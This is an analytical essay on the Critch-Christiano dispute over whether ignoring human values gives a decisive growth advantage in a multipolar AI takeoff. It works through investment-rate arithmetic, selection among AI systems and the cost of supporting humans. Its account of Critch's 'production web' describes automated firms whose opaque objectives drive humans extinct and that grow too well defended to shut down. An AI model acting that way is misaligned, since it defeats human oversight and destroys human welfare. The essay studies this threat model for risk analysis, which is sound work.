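# Does Ignoring Human Values Give a Tiny or a Decisive Advantage Early in a Multipolar AI Takeoff?

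## The disagreement between Critch and Christiano, and the terms it uses

An AI takeoff is a period in which artificial intelligence improves so fast that economic growth speeds up many times over and the balance of power between firms and states can shift within years. In a unipolar takeoff, one firm or state gets so far ahead that the others have little influence. In a multipolar takeoff, several firms or states have advanced AI at the same time and none can impose its will on the others, so they compete for money, raw materials and influence while the economy grows very quickly.

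Some of these competitors will care what happens to people and spend part of their income on it, while others might not. If the ones that spend nothing on people grow faster, they will own a larger share of the world each year. If they grow a lot faster, human welfare could end up being ignored even though most of the competitors started out wanting to protect it. In the spring of 2021, Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano, two researchers on the risks of advanced AI, disagreed about how large this growth advantage would be. Christiano called it tiny and gave numerical estimates. Critch agreed that looking after humans costs very little in the long run, but he thought that early in a multipolar takeoff the advantage would be large enough that actors who want only power would win.

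For a firm or a state, "ignoring human values" is mostly a matter of budgets and procedures, and it doesn't require hostility to anyone. A firm does it when it drains the aquifer that a town drinks from because that water is cheapest, or skips human approval of its decisions because approval takes a week. A state does it when it lets its citizens' living standards sink to whatever level leaves the most for factories and weapons. An actor that behaves better may give up some growth because it spends money, loses time or refuses profitable options. Christiano calls that loss "overhead".

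The investment rate, or savings rate, is the fraction of its income that an actor puts into growing its wealth or power. A company that earns $100 million, pays $20 million to shareholders who spend it on themselves and puts $80 million into new data centers has an investment rate of 80%. A state's missiles can also count as investment if they help it take or keep resources. A full reinvestor has an investment rate of 100% and spends nothing on human welfare or any other end. A human-values actor competes for the same resources but spends some of them on people, now or later. An actor that wants humans to flourish in fifty years can invest almost everything today, and its accounts will look much like a full reinvestor's until it starts spending on people.

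### The production web

Critch, a former algorithmic stock trader who had moved into AI risk research, made his case through short stories. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which he posted on the discussion site LessWrong on 31 March 2021, contains several in which humanity dies out because of AI, though no single person or machine is the cause. Most are versions of one story about a "production web".

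The story opens with a new algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing tech companies turn it into management software that reads a company's cash flows and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly their whole job, including conflict resolution. The most automated companies close deals faster, and those that hold back fall behind. Soon the automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, along with robotic manufacturers, form a web of trade that can run without outside input. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave on generous terms. Each company loosely aims to maximize production in its sector, but its true objectives are encoded in opaque networks of parameters that were once tuned for productive business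 practice. Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to bring antitrust cases against the companies. Because banks are too slow for them, the companies switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are too well defended to shut down, and people depend on them too much for daily needs. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen gradually run out, until humans can no longer survive.

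Critch told several versions of this story, all with the same ending. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate instead of dropping out, and countries with loose rules attract the companies until stricter countries either relax their rules or fall behind. Critch wanted to draw attention to processes that continue no matter who carries out which step, which he called robust agent-agnostic processes. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the group keeps going and the straggler hurries to catch up. In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. If Critch is right, repairing or switching off one company's AI will not be enough, because another company will take over its part.

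A later reviewer of the post, who recommended it to everyone they mentored, was still unconvinced by an assumption in nearly every version of the story, that a large part of the economy can and will make the most efficient change available. Real companies, if they are big enough, can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers sometimes revolt. This objection is central to the dispute because the production web story shows what happens if neglecting people gives a large enough advantage, and Critch had to assume the size of that advantage to tell the story.

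### The exchange in the comments

The argument under the post began when Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, objected that the machines in the stories simply fail to do what their users and owners want. That is a failure of single-single alignment, the problem of getting one AI system to do what its one principal (a person, firm or state) wants, and competition isn't needed to explain it. Critch asked which decision in the story showed such a failure.

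Christiano answered that he had read it the same way. He argued that a firm whose AI served its shareholders would also automate fully, join the web of trade and produce about as efficiently as possible, and he asked at what point it would start using its resources against those shareholders. He granted that competition makes everyone produce and save a great deal, but he did not think this settled what a society eventually does with the proceeds. He then considered the objection that investment rates must converge on 100% because anyone who invests less gets outcompeted. Preserving human values seemed to him to require very little loss of efficiency, even over cosmological time, and he cited Carl Shulman's work on that question. He accepted that competition could still do harm, through a space race with insecure property rights or through war between blocs with higher and lower savings rates.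 But he thought that even a bloc that saved so much that its humans could not live would gain only "a tiny advantage".

Critch agreed with Christiano about producing and saving, and agreed that the long-run cost of supporting humans is tiny. He also agreed that in the limit the machines do nothing except invest with maximal efficiency, though he considered that limit inconsistent with human existence. He disputed "the tininess of the advantage" that ignoring human values gives early on, during a multipolar takeoff. He thought that entities with no plan for their resources except to acquire more would quickly outcompete entities that care about such things as people having good relationships with their children, and that the creators of all these entities would fail to strike the bargain that could prevent this.

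Christiano went after the word "quickly". Such entities win very slowly, he replied, and he gave an example in which an actor that saves 95% while the average is 99% loses about half its share of the world by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. Then he asked Critch to explain what the advantage was. He listed some candidates himself, and added that he thought none of them was Critch's view:

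- Alignment failures: it might be easier to build a corporation that maximizes widgets than one over which shareholders keep meaningful control.
- Savings: the world as a whole saves only about 25% of its income, power-seeking entities would save closer to 100%, and effective tax rates would fall, for instance because states compete with one another.
- A costly environment: keeping the planet hospitable to humans might become very expensive relative to GDP. Christiano knew many versions of this idea and found none of them plausible.

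The list is useful partly because its items are so different. The savings gap already exists, and a gap between 25% and 100% is not tiny, so Christiano's position depends on human-values actors saving far more during a takeoff than people save now. The disadvantage from alignment depends on how the technology turns out, while we can try to estimate the disadvantage from keeping the planet habitable.

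Critch named the cost of coordination instead of any of the three. He described a power-maximizing subculture that grows up inside one of two rival powers and makes its host faster and more productive, which pushes the other power into tolerating the same thing. He wrote that each step would give an advantage too small to alarm a regulator, but that the advantages would not be tiny when added up over time. Christiano still wanted to know why such a subculture would outcompete people who care about human flourishing and also invest. He suggested that Critch might have in mind an argument by Wei Dai, another writer on the site, that groups with uniform values coordinate better than groups with mixed ones. Critch agreed that this was an important part of it, and added that people with human values would often find it easiest to gain influence by copying the power-maximizers or investing in them.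 Christiano then asked why the power-maximizers were better at gaining influence in the first place, and why rival firms in the production web, each out for its own profit, would cooperate so well.

Critch replied that automated firms might well agree to charge each other less when both gained, and said he would collect the main confusions into a new post. Shulman had joined in to argue that a handful of powerful governments would stop such a race before it killed them. Nobody had conceded the main point. Critch had not estimated how large an effect his proposed mechanism would have. Christiano had estimated the effect of saving, but had said this was probably not the mechanism Critch meant.

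On 7 April 2021 Christiano also published his own catastrophe story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. He had written it some months earlier, and Critch's post, which he called similar in many ways, reminded him to publish it. So the two largely agreed that a world of competing automated firms could end badly, but Christiano classified that outcome as an alignment failure and Critch classified it as a failure to bargain.

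### Workers, owners and beneficiaries

Much of the confusion in the thread comes from treating several contests as one. If robots replaced all the workers in a hospital, the labor would be mechanical, but the values directing it could still be those of a human board, and the thing of value it produced could still be the patients' health.

Human labor will probably be unable to compete with machines. Christiano had already said so in *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014), where he expected growth rates to rise at least tenfold and human wages to fall, "probably very far". He distinguished the fall in wages from the possibility that values other than human ones would also shape the future, so that people could discuss the two separately. Humans without jobs might still be rich in absolute terms, because they could own some of the machines.

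Owning the machines may even give more control over the future than owning capital does today. Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, started from a deliberately naive model in which resources are controlled by values rather than people. A value controls a resource if somebody is using the resource to serve that value. Values whose holders invest everything keep their share of the world indefinitely, while values whose holders consume lose share. The model fits the present badly because most income goes to wages, so the owner of 1% of the world's capital collects only about 0.3% of its output, and taxes take part of that. The owner also dies, and the heirs and managers want slightly different things. If machines do the work, though, the owner of 1% of the resources also owns about 1% of the machine workers, and can pass the estate to a machine manager with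 exactly the same values. Christiano wrote that in that world humans matter as decision-makers and no longer as workers.

This is why one step in the production web needs care. Critch counted humans among the slower and less powerful production processes that competition eliminates. As workers, perhaps they are. It doesn't follow that competition eliminates them as owners, or as the people for whose benefit the machines run. (For people who own nothing, the difference may be little comfort.)

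Ownership means little if the machines don't obey, which brings back single-single alignment. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and warned against rounding numbers close to 1 up to exactly 1, since 0.9999 to the millionth power is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The warning matters if small departures from what the principal wants compound. Christiano was happy to talk in degrees, but he did not accept that the machines in the story were anywhere near 0.9999, because in his view they know they could do something far better for their principals and don't care.

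Another commenter pointed out that even a perfectly obedient AI may have been given the wrong goal. An AI told to raise a company's share price could harm the shareholders by poisoning the town they live in, or by ruining a competitor whose shares they also hold.

Making AI systems obedient can also slow an actor's growth. An AI system that does what its principal wants may cost more, or be able to do less, than one that doesn't. This difference is called an alignment tax, and it is part of a human-values actor's overhead. Christiano suspected that it was the main part, and he thought the overhead would be extremely low "unless single-single alignment turns out to be hard".

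Critch and Christiano disagreed about whether human values would still handicap the actor who holds them if AI systems were obedient and making them so took little effort. Critch has since made his side more explicit. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he put the chance of human extinction from losing control of one of the first very capable systems at about 35%, and added another 50% for what he called industrial dehumanization. In that process, the industries that machines need, such as mining, construction and freight, flourish, while those that only humans need, such as healthcare and farming, die out. The AI may be perfectly obedient, but to people who don't much mind if humanity ends. Critch expected between 1% and 10% of humans to go along with the process and gain power from it until they died too.

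Critch's evidence that such people exist comes from his own conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI, a surprising number of whom seemed fine with the idea. This gives some reason to believe they exist, but not that they would win. If 1% of people hold 1% of the wealth, they have to outgrow everyone else 99-fold to own half of it. If they start with 10% of the wealth, they have to outgrow everyone else ninefold. Recruits or a war could reduce the growth they need. Otherwise, Critch's forecast requires the kind of growth advantage that Christiano had called tiny.

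### The quantities in dispute

The disagreement therefore depends on magnitudes, starting with the overhead, which is how much growth a human-values actor loses through spending, delays and refused opportunities. Christiano's figures covered the spending, but Critch was mostly worried about the delays and refused opportunities.

How long the loss compounds matters just as much. If two actors start at the same size and one grows a percentage point a year more slowly, it will be about 2% smaller than the other after two years and a little more than a third of the other's size after a century. A takeoff involves a great deal of growth in a few years, so years may be the wrong unit. Christiano's example used the growth of the economy instead.

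A small lead could also be decisive if there is a threshold. If influence is simply proportional to wealth, an actor with 45% against a rival's 55% has lost only a little and can still feed and protect its people. If 55% is enough to win a war, or to seize and hold the last unclaimed resources, the actor with 45% loses everything. Christiano named war and insecure property rights as the most likely ways for competition to do harm, but neither he nor Critch estimated how large a lead would be decisive.

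## How a gap in investment rates changes who owns what

Suppose two actors own the same kinds of assets and earn the same return on them, but one reinvests more of its income. Working out how far ahead that actor gets takes only simple arithmetic and a little information about the takeoff.

Write r for the return, meaning the income that each unit of wealth earns in a year, and s for the investment rate. An actor with wealth W earns rW a year and reinvests s times that amount, so its wealth grows at the rate s × r. With continuous compounding, T years of this multiply its wealth by e^(srT). Now let a rival invest at the rate s₁, and call the rival's growth factor G. An actor that invests at the rate s₂ over the same period grows by a factor of

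G^(s₂/s₁).

The return and the number of years drop out because they affect only how soon the rival reaches G. If the rival invests everything and the other actor invests half, the exponent is one half, so the slower actor has grown tenfold by the time the rival has grown a hundredfold. This is true whether the growth takes two centuries or two years. It also holds if the return changes from month to month, as it presumably would in a takeoff, so long as both actors earn the same return at any given moment.

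If two actors invest at equal rates, the exponent is 1 and their relative sizes don't change. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Forethought's analysis of national growth in a takeoff, gives the example of a US economy eight times the size of Britain's, which stays eight times as large if both grow at the same exponential rate. If the rates differ, the slower investor's wealth relative to its rival's halves each time the rival's wealth goes through s₁/(s₁ − s₂) doublings.

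According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), the world economy has grown 14-fold in the past 75 years, or a little under four doublings. At that pace, it would take about 260 years to grow 10,000-fold, or 13.3 doublings. A takeoff might fit the same growth into a decade or two. People would have less time to react, but the formula would give the same final division of wealth, because the effect of a given savings gap depends on how many times the economy doubles, not on how long that takes.

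### Christiano's 95% against 99%

In Christiano's example, the average actor invests 99% of its income, one actor invests 95%, and the economy grows 10,000-fold. That one actor grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, so its share of the world falls by 31%. Christiano put the fall at "about half" and did not show his working.

The actor loses more if it spends from everything it owns, not only from its income. In a simple example, farmers hold all their wealth as grain. After each harvest, most of them eat 1% of their grain and plant the rest, but one eats 5%. That farmer's share of all the grain shrinks by about 4% each harvest, a factor of 0.95/0.99. If the total doubles with each harvest, 10,000-fold growth takes 13.3 harvests, and by then the farmer's share has fallen by 42%. This is close to "about half", so Christiano may have done a similar calculation in his head.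 The extra loss comes from eating from the whole stock, not from calculating consumption only once per doubling. If the farmers ate the same percentages of only the newly grown grain, still once per doubling, the loss would be 24%.

An investment rate is normally a fraction of income, so 31% is the better figure for the example as Christiano worded it. His argument doesn't depend on which method is used, since either way the actor ends up thousands of times richer than it began and keeps more than half of its original share. With continuous compounding, its share doesn't halve until the economy has doubled almost 25 times, growing 28 million-fold.

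A small loss that recurs every round can do far more damage, though, than the same loss once per doubling, if there are many more rounds than doublings. Suppose the total in the grain example grows by only 1% per harvest. It then takes 926 harvests to grow 10,000-fold, and the farmer who eats 5% each time ends up with practically nothing, because the land yields only about 2% and the farmer is using up capital. No sensible investor would keep that up for long.

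### Full reinvestment against today's savings rate

Suppose a reinvestor saves all of its income while everyone else saves 25%, which is Christiano's figure for our world. By the time the reinvestor's wealth has grown 10,000-fold, everyone else's has grown by 10,000 to the power of one quarter, or tenfold. If the reinvestor started with 1% of the world's wealth, it now has 100 times the world's original wealth and everyone else together has 9.9 times, so it owns about 91% of the total. If it had saved 99% and everyone else 95%, it would own about 1.4%.

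The table shows some cases between those two. In each row, an actor starts with 1% of all wealth, and its wealth grows 10,000-fold. The last column shows how many times its wealth has to double before it owns half of everything.

| Its investment rate | Everyone else's rate | Growth of everyone else | Its final share | Doublings until it owns half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 6,900-fold | 1.4% | 164 |
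| 100% | 90% | 4,000-fold | 2.5% | 66 |
| 100% | 75% | 1,000-fold | 9% | 27 |
| 100% | 50% | 100-fold | 50% | 13 |
| 100% | 25% | 10-fold | 91% | 9 |

So Christiano's "tiny" fits the top two rows but not the bottom two. In the last row, the reinvestor owns more than everyone else combined once the world economy has grown ninefold, which is less than it grew in the past 75 years.

No family of extreme savers has taken over already, partly because most income is still wages. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell gives another reason, which is that capital has so far needed workers. Hammers lose value when there are too few people to use them, so when the rich accumulate capital, they lower its return and raise wages. Trammell expects full automation to end this effect, because robots would stay useful even as their numbers grew. People who consistently saved more would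 then keep getting richer relative to everyone else.

The wide gap would also make Critch's forecast about industrial dehumanization easier to believe. If the people willing to go along with human extinction held 10% of the wealth and reinvested all of it, while everyone else invested 25%, they would own half of everything before the world economy had grown fourfold. If they invested 99% and everyone else invested 95%, it would take 78 doublings. As far as saving is concerned, the dispute is therefore mostly about how much human-values actors will invest during a takeoff. If these actors spend a fixed amount on people rather than a fixed percentage, their investment rate will rise as they get richer, and the formula will overstate their losses.

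### Doublings and rounds of selection

The closest thing to a calculation on Critch's side of the argument is his warning about 0.9999 to the millionth power. That warning concerned alignment, so applying it here requires identifying what would have to happen a million times.

It can't be doublings of the economy, because the available energy limits how many there can be. The Energy Institute puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at more than 600 exajoules, an average of about 19 terawatts. The International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B3* (2015) gives the standard value for the Sun's output as 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts. The Sun's output is therefore about 20 trillion times the world's energy supply, or 44 doublings. A hundred billion stars like the Sun would add only about 37 more.

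Energy use is an imperfect proxy for wealth because an economy can come to produce more with each joule. Over the past 75 years, energy demand rose sixfold while the economy grew 14-fold. If that relationship held, 44 doublings of energy use would accompany about 65 doublings of output. An actor that lost 0.01% of its share at each of those 65 doublings would lose about 0.65% of its share in total.

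(Christiano's own example looks less comfortable over this distance. After 44 doublings, the actor that invests 95% against an average of 99% has 29% of its original share. I would not call that tiny, though it is 29% of the original share of an economy 20 trillion times larger.)

Critch's arithmetic therefore needs rounds of something other than growth, most obviously selection. People copy the AI systems or firms that do well and drop the ones that do badly, and they can do this repeatedly without the total growing. If a trait reduces its bearers' numbers relative to everyone else's by one part in ten thousand per round, that ratio halves after about 6,900 rounds and falls to a hundredth of its starting value after about 46,000, so a million rounds would be more than enough. The first 6,900 rounds would take 19 years at one a day and less than ten months at one an hour.

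*Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, a 2026 paper by the MIT finance researchers Lo and Zhao, uses a model to show how selection can proceed without growth. Each member of a lineage takes one of two actions, and the environment determines which one succeeds in that generation. Members that took the successful action leave m offspring, and the rest leave none. Because m is the same for every lineage, it cancels out of the ratio between any two lineages' sizes, so their shares can shift even if the total population never grows.

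In this model, a lineage does best over the long run by splitting its members between the two actions in proportion to each action's odds of success. Lo and Zhao show that for small errors in the split, the growth a lineage loses rises with the square of the error. If the odds are even, a lineage whose split is off by 0.7 percentage points loses about 0.01% of growth per generation on average, which happens to match Critch's number. A lineage that is off by ten points loses about 2% and halves in size relative to the best lineage about every 34 generations. If overhead behaves like this, slight departures from growth-maximizing behavior barely slow a lineage's growth, but large ones slow it enough to leave the lineage far behind.

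People already copy and modify AI models on a large scale, but the number of models doesn't tell us how many rounds of compounding to expect. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and traced which models had been adapted from which. Models resembled their relatives, and some traits drifted in a consistent direction. Licenses became more permissive, for instance, and documentation became shorter. However, compounding depends on how many generations separate a model from its earliest ancestor, and a large family tree may have few generations. If every model had two offspring, it would take only 20 generations to produce more than two million models, and fewer if models had more offspring.

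Future rounds could come much faster. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) identifies training as the main selection pressure on today's most powerful systems, but suggests that replacing agents based on their performance after release could become more relevant. Changing an agent's prompts can alter its behavior even faster, without training a new model. Firms might also open and close more quickly if software could found and run them.

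*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents (2026)* simulates 512 users of AI assistants over 2,000 generations, in which less successful users tend to imitate more successful ones. At Critch's 0.9999 per generation, 2,000 generations would cut a trait's relative numbers by 18%, but in a population of 512, chance would probably matter more than so small a disadvantage. The simulated users sometimes imitated less successful users or changed strategy at random, and the population kept fluctuating around a mix of strategies instead of settling on one. This is a problem for Critch's calculation, which multiplies the same small loss a million times with no noise.

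The calculation also assumes that caring about humans is a handicap in every round. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares AI systems that spend some of their resources on serving humans with systems that put everything into their own replication, which is close to the contest between human-values actors and full reinvestors. Helping humans slows replication in normal times. But systems of the same lineage share infrastructure and can all fail together. If humans favor the systems that helped them when deciding which to restore, a lineage that gives some help can grow faster in the long run than one that gives none.

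Lo and Zhao find that this protection fails if humans are too inaccurate at picking out the systems that helped them, or if the systems become good enough at repairing themselves without humans. Selection then favors no help at all. Even when selection favors some help, it may be too little for humans to survive. So the factor per round could be above 1 early on and drop below it later, as AI systems become more independent.

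Even very rapid selection among AI systems need not change who owns anything. A company can replace its management software ten thousand times and still belong to the same shareholders. They lose out if each version is slightly less faithful to their wishes than the last and nobody notices. If they test every new version against what they originally wanted, a faithfulness score of 0.9999 stays at 0.9999. If they only check that it behaves about as well as its predecessor, the errors compound as in Critch's calculation. His figure is therefore more useful in an argument about delegation than in one about saving.

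### Equal returns, secure property and no transfers

Trammell lists four conditions under which income inequality would stabilize after full automation: everyone faces the same tax rate, suffers no shocks to their wealth, saves at the same rate and earns the same interest rate. The formula above lets saving rates differ but keeps the other three conditions.

Equal returns are a strong assumption. If returns differ, the exponent becomes (s₂ × r₂)/(s₁ × r₁), so earning a tenth less reduces an actor's share as much as investing a tenth less. An actor that matches its rivals' investment rate but earns a tenth less on its wealth loses 60% of its share by the time its rivals' wealth has grown 10,000-fold. If it earns half as much, it loses 99%. The delays and refused opportunities that worried Critch would lower an actor's return even if it spent almost nothing on people.

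Investors also earn different returns for reasons that have little to do with their values. Trammell cites evidence that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with the size of the endowment. Large investors can spread the fixed cost of good advice over more money. They can also buy into young private firms that are closed to small savers. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Investors who take too little or too much risk also see their wealth grow more slowly in the long run than those who maximize the expected logarithm of wealth.

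These differences could help a kind billionaire as easily as a ruthless one, but they favor whoever is rich when the takeoff begins. If an actor's return keeps rising with its size, an early lead can be self-reinforcing, which the formula rules out.

The formula also leaves out theft and conquest. Christiano thought war typically expropriates wealth much faster than low-tax countries outgrow their neighbors. An actor that loses 31% of its wealth in one war is set back as much as the 95% investor is over 13 doublings of peaceful competition.

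Taxes can work in the other direction. Christiano pointed out that they typically move far more from high savers to low savers than would be needed to offset the gap in his example. A subsidy worth 4% of the 95% investor's income would hold that investor's share steady. In a world that invests 25%, a government would have to tax away about 75% of a small full reinvestor's income to keep its share from growing.

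## What it costs to keep humans alive and well during fast growth

The cost of keeping people fed, housed and healthy is closer to a fixed amount than a fixed percentage of income, because people don't eat 10,000 times as much when the economy grows 10,000-fold. It therefore takes a smaller share of an actor's income every year as the actor's wealth grows. An investment rate expresses spending on people as a percentage of income, which better fits an actor that consumes more as it gets richer.

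### A fixed bill

Call the bill C per year. An actor with wealth W earns rW, pays C and reinvests the rest, so its wealth changes at the rate rW − C. To see where this leads, imagine that the actor splits its starting wealth W₀ into two funds. The first holds C/r. It earns exactly C a year, which pays the bill forever and leaves the fund the same size. The second holds everything else and grows as fast as a full reinvestor's wealth, because it has no bills to pay. Together they hold

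W(t) = (W₀ − C/r)e^(rt) + C/r.

So paying C every year forever slows the actor's growth as much as setting aside C/r once, on the first day.

Suppose the actor starts with 100 and the bill is fixed at 2. At a 5% return, the first fund has to hold 40, which is 40% of the actor's endowment. At a 50% return, it has to hold only 4, or 4%. The bill also takes 40% of the actor's initial income at a 5% return and 4% at a 50% return. However long growth continues, the actor never falls further than that 40% or 4% behind an equally rich actor that reinvests everything. At a 5% return, it would still be 60% of the reinvestor's size when the reinvestor had grown 10,000-fold. If it had kept spending 40% of its income instead, it would be only 2.5% of the reinvestor's size.

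Christiano went further in his exchange with Critch, writing that an actor could secure a rapidly rising quality of life for all humans with a small fraction of its initial endowment. If the annual cost C grows at a rate g, the first fund must grow at g too, so it can pay out only r − g of its value each year and must start at C/(r − g). At a 50% return, keeping living standards constant costs 4% of the endowment, and improving them by 10% a year costs 5%. Improving them by 25% a year still costs only 8%, so Christiano's claim holds easily when returns are that high.

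It fails when returns are low. At a 5% return, supporting living standards that rise 2% a year costs 67% of the endowment. It can also fail when the actor is poor compared with the people it supports. With starting wealth of 10 and the same bill of 2, the actor gives up 40% of its wealth at a 50% return and goes bankrupt in less than six years at a 5% return.

A bill that grows as fast as the return is worse still, because no fund is large enough to pay it forever. An actor that starts with 100 and a bill that starts at 2 a year runs out of money after 50 years, whatever the return. At a 50% return, this may not matter much, because a rival that reinvests everything grows 10,000-fold in only 18 years, and by then the actor has lost 37% of its size relative to that rival. At a 5% return, the rival has grown only 12-fold when the actor goes bankrupt.

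### The bill for eight billion people

The result depends on the return, and so on how fast an automated economy could grow. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates this from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder replaces workers with robots and computer chips, then calculates the fastest the economy could grow if it used all its output to expand. Output could double roughly once a year, even with 2017 production methods. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive changes little, because they are a small part of total output.

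Doubling once a year corresponds to a continuously compounded return of 69%. Forethought puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. The table shows how much of that capital its owners would have to give up, in the sense of the two funds, to support 8.2 billion people who earned nothing. The last row uses the IMF's figure of about $209 trillion for world output in 2025 (quoted in the blog post *The Kelvin Limit*, 2026), minus the quarter that the world saves.

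| What each person gets | Cost per year | Capital given up at a 5% return | Capital given up at a 69% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 a day | $9 trillion | 45% | 3% |
| $10 a day | $30 trillion | more than all of it | 11% |
| Today's average consumption | $157 trillion | more than all of it | 57% |

These figures are rough. The output figure adjusts for lower prices in poor countries, but the capital figure may not. If output took two years to double, every entry in the last column would double, and the owners could not afford the last row.

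Still, the table shows that supporting humanity would be cheap only under some assumptions. Once the economy was fully automated, it would cost very little to keep everyone out of the deepest poverty. But if the owners had to start paying immediately, keeping everyone at today's average would cost more than half of the capital, a much larger share than Christiano had in mind.

They probably won't have to start immediately. People will still earn wages while robots are scarce, and Binder thinks factories might hire more of them while the investment boom lasts. If capital has grown eightfold by the time wages disappear, the last row falls from 57% to 7%. An actor that wants to give people much more than they have now is also better off waiting. Binder estimates that physical output would have to be more than ten times what it is now for everyone on Earth to live as well as rich Americans do.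 That is impossible at first, but after 1,000-fold growth it would take only a little over 1% of output.

An actor that won't delay consumption falls far behind. Binder also considers an economy that reinvests only half of its output and doubles every 20 months. People in it would do very well, because the goods and services they receive would double just as fast. After ten years, though, that economy would have grown 64-fold, while one that reinvested everything would have grown about 1,000-fold. Consumption would still take half of its output, however large the economy became.

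The first few years would be difficult even for a patient actor. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive before they became cheaper. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Building and running a hospital in those years would use cranes and power that could otherwise be used for a robot factory.

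Later on, most manufactured goods should be very cheap, but land could be expensive. A house might cost almost nothing to build, while the plot under it costs whatever somebody would pay to put a solar farm there. If industry doubles every year and the amount of land stays the same, rents could rise about as fast as the economy. People who own their land may be fine, since they could sell it and live well somewhere else. But no fund would be large enough for an actor that has to rent or buy land for its people as prices rise that fast.

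### Sunlight and waste heat

Everyone also needs a tolerable climate, and growth on the scale of Christiano's example would threaten that. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) put the sunlight that Earth intercepts at about 5.5 million exajoules a year and human energy use at 633 exajoules. The sunlight is about 8,650 times human energy use, so if energy use kept pace with the economy, 10,000-fold growth would take more energy than all the sunlight that reaches the planet.

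In an industrial explosion, energy use would probably follow output quite closely, because the economy Binder describes makes mostly machinery, materials and energy. Over the past 75 years, energy use has grown more slowly than the economy. If that relationship held, 10,000-fold growth would require only about 520 times as much energy as we use now, but I doubt that it would.

Competition for land would begin well before industry used all the sunlight. Suppose half the sunlight reaches the ground and solar panels turn a quarter of that into electricity. Panels covering all land, including every farm and city, would then produce about 300 times as much energy as we use today. An economy that doubles every year, along with its energy use, would reach that level in a little over eight years.

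Nuclear fusion would need far less land and would not run short of fuel. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the deuterium in the oceans could supply today's energy demand for about 25 billion years. But nearly all the energy we use ends up as heat, and a planet can get rid of more heat only by becoming hotter. Greater efficiency helps only if it reduces total energy use. Solar power adds less heat because much of the sunlight it uses would have warmed the planet anyway, although dark panels absorb more sunlight than the pale desert they might cover.

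Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water after energy use had grown about 22,000-fold. At 15% a year, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand, that would take 67 years. If energy use doubled every year, it would take less than 15. *The Kelvin Limit* points out that humans would be unable to live on Earth long before then.

We can roughly estimate how much waste heat would warm the planet. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, and Earth absorbs about 3.8 million exajoules of sunlight a year at an average surface temperature of about 15 °C. If we used 100 times as much energy as today, none of it from the Sun, the surface would warm by a little over 1 °C. At 1,000 times, it would warm by about 11 °C. These figures exclude greenhouse gas emissions and feedbacks such as extra water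 vapor, which would add to the warming. If energy use doubled every year, the planet would go from the first level to the second in just over three years. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) uses simple models to study waste heat on any Earth-like planet where energy use keeps growing exponentially.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments for and against it, concludes that physical limits are very unlikely to prevent AI from causing explosive growth this century, because we are too far from those limits. That seems right about growth, since even ten doublings would be enormous. But factories can operate in a climate where wheat can't grow, so people run into physical limits before industry does.

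An actor that ignores humans can tolerate more warming, which gives it some extra room to grow on Earth. If it relies on nuclear power, it can use ten times as much energy at 11 °C of warming as at 1 °C. This tenfold advantage is not tiny, but it matters only if industry grows that large before it can expand into space.

Heat also spreads around the whole planet, so a government can't keep Earth cool while its rivals keep heating it, though it can feed its own citizens whatever they do. If it alone limits its heat output, it gives up growth, and its citizens may still end up living in cooled shelters. The fixed-bill formula doesn't account for this, because no amount that one actor could spend would keep the planet cool.

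### The price of clean energy

Greenhouse gases would probably become a problem before waste heat. Binder estimates that an automated economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double, at today's production costs for solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants. In four years, an economy that doubled every year by burning whatever was cheapest would grow 16-fold, while a clean one would grow between fourfold and about sixfold. If the two started at the same size, the clean economy would end up 25% to 40% as large as the other.

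That loss is bigger than the one the fixed bill causes at high returns. It comes from refusing a profitable option, which is the kind of overhead Critch meant, and it occurs early in the takeoff, as he predicted.

There are reasons to expect a smaller loss. Solar panels and batteries would presumably get cheaper when robots made them in enormous numbers, and Binder doesn't expect technology to stay the same for more than a few doublings. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Coal would last longer, but Nachtrieb and Smith's resource figures imply that all the world's coal, oil and gas would be gone in less than ten years if they supplied an economy whose energy use doubled every year. The dirty economy would then have to switch away from fossil fuels too, and its lead would remain but stop growing.

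### What sparing Earth costs

Keeping humans alive and well would take a far smaller share of the resources of space than of Earth's. If everyone lived like a wealthy American and humanity used ten times as much energy as it does now, it would need about half a trillionth of the Sun's output. Leaving Earth all of its sunlight would take almost 900 times more, but this is still less than half a billionth of the Sun's output, a negligible sacrifice for an actor that had the rest.

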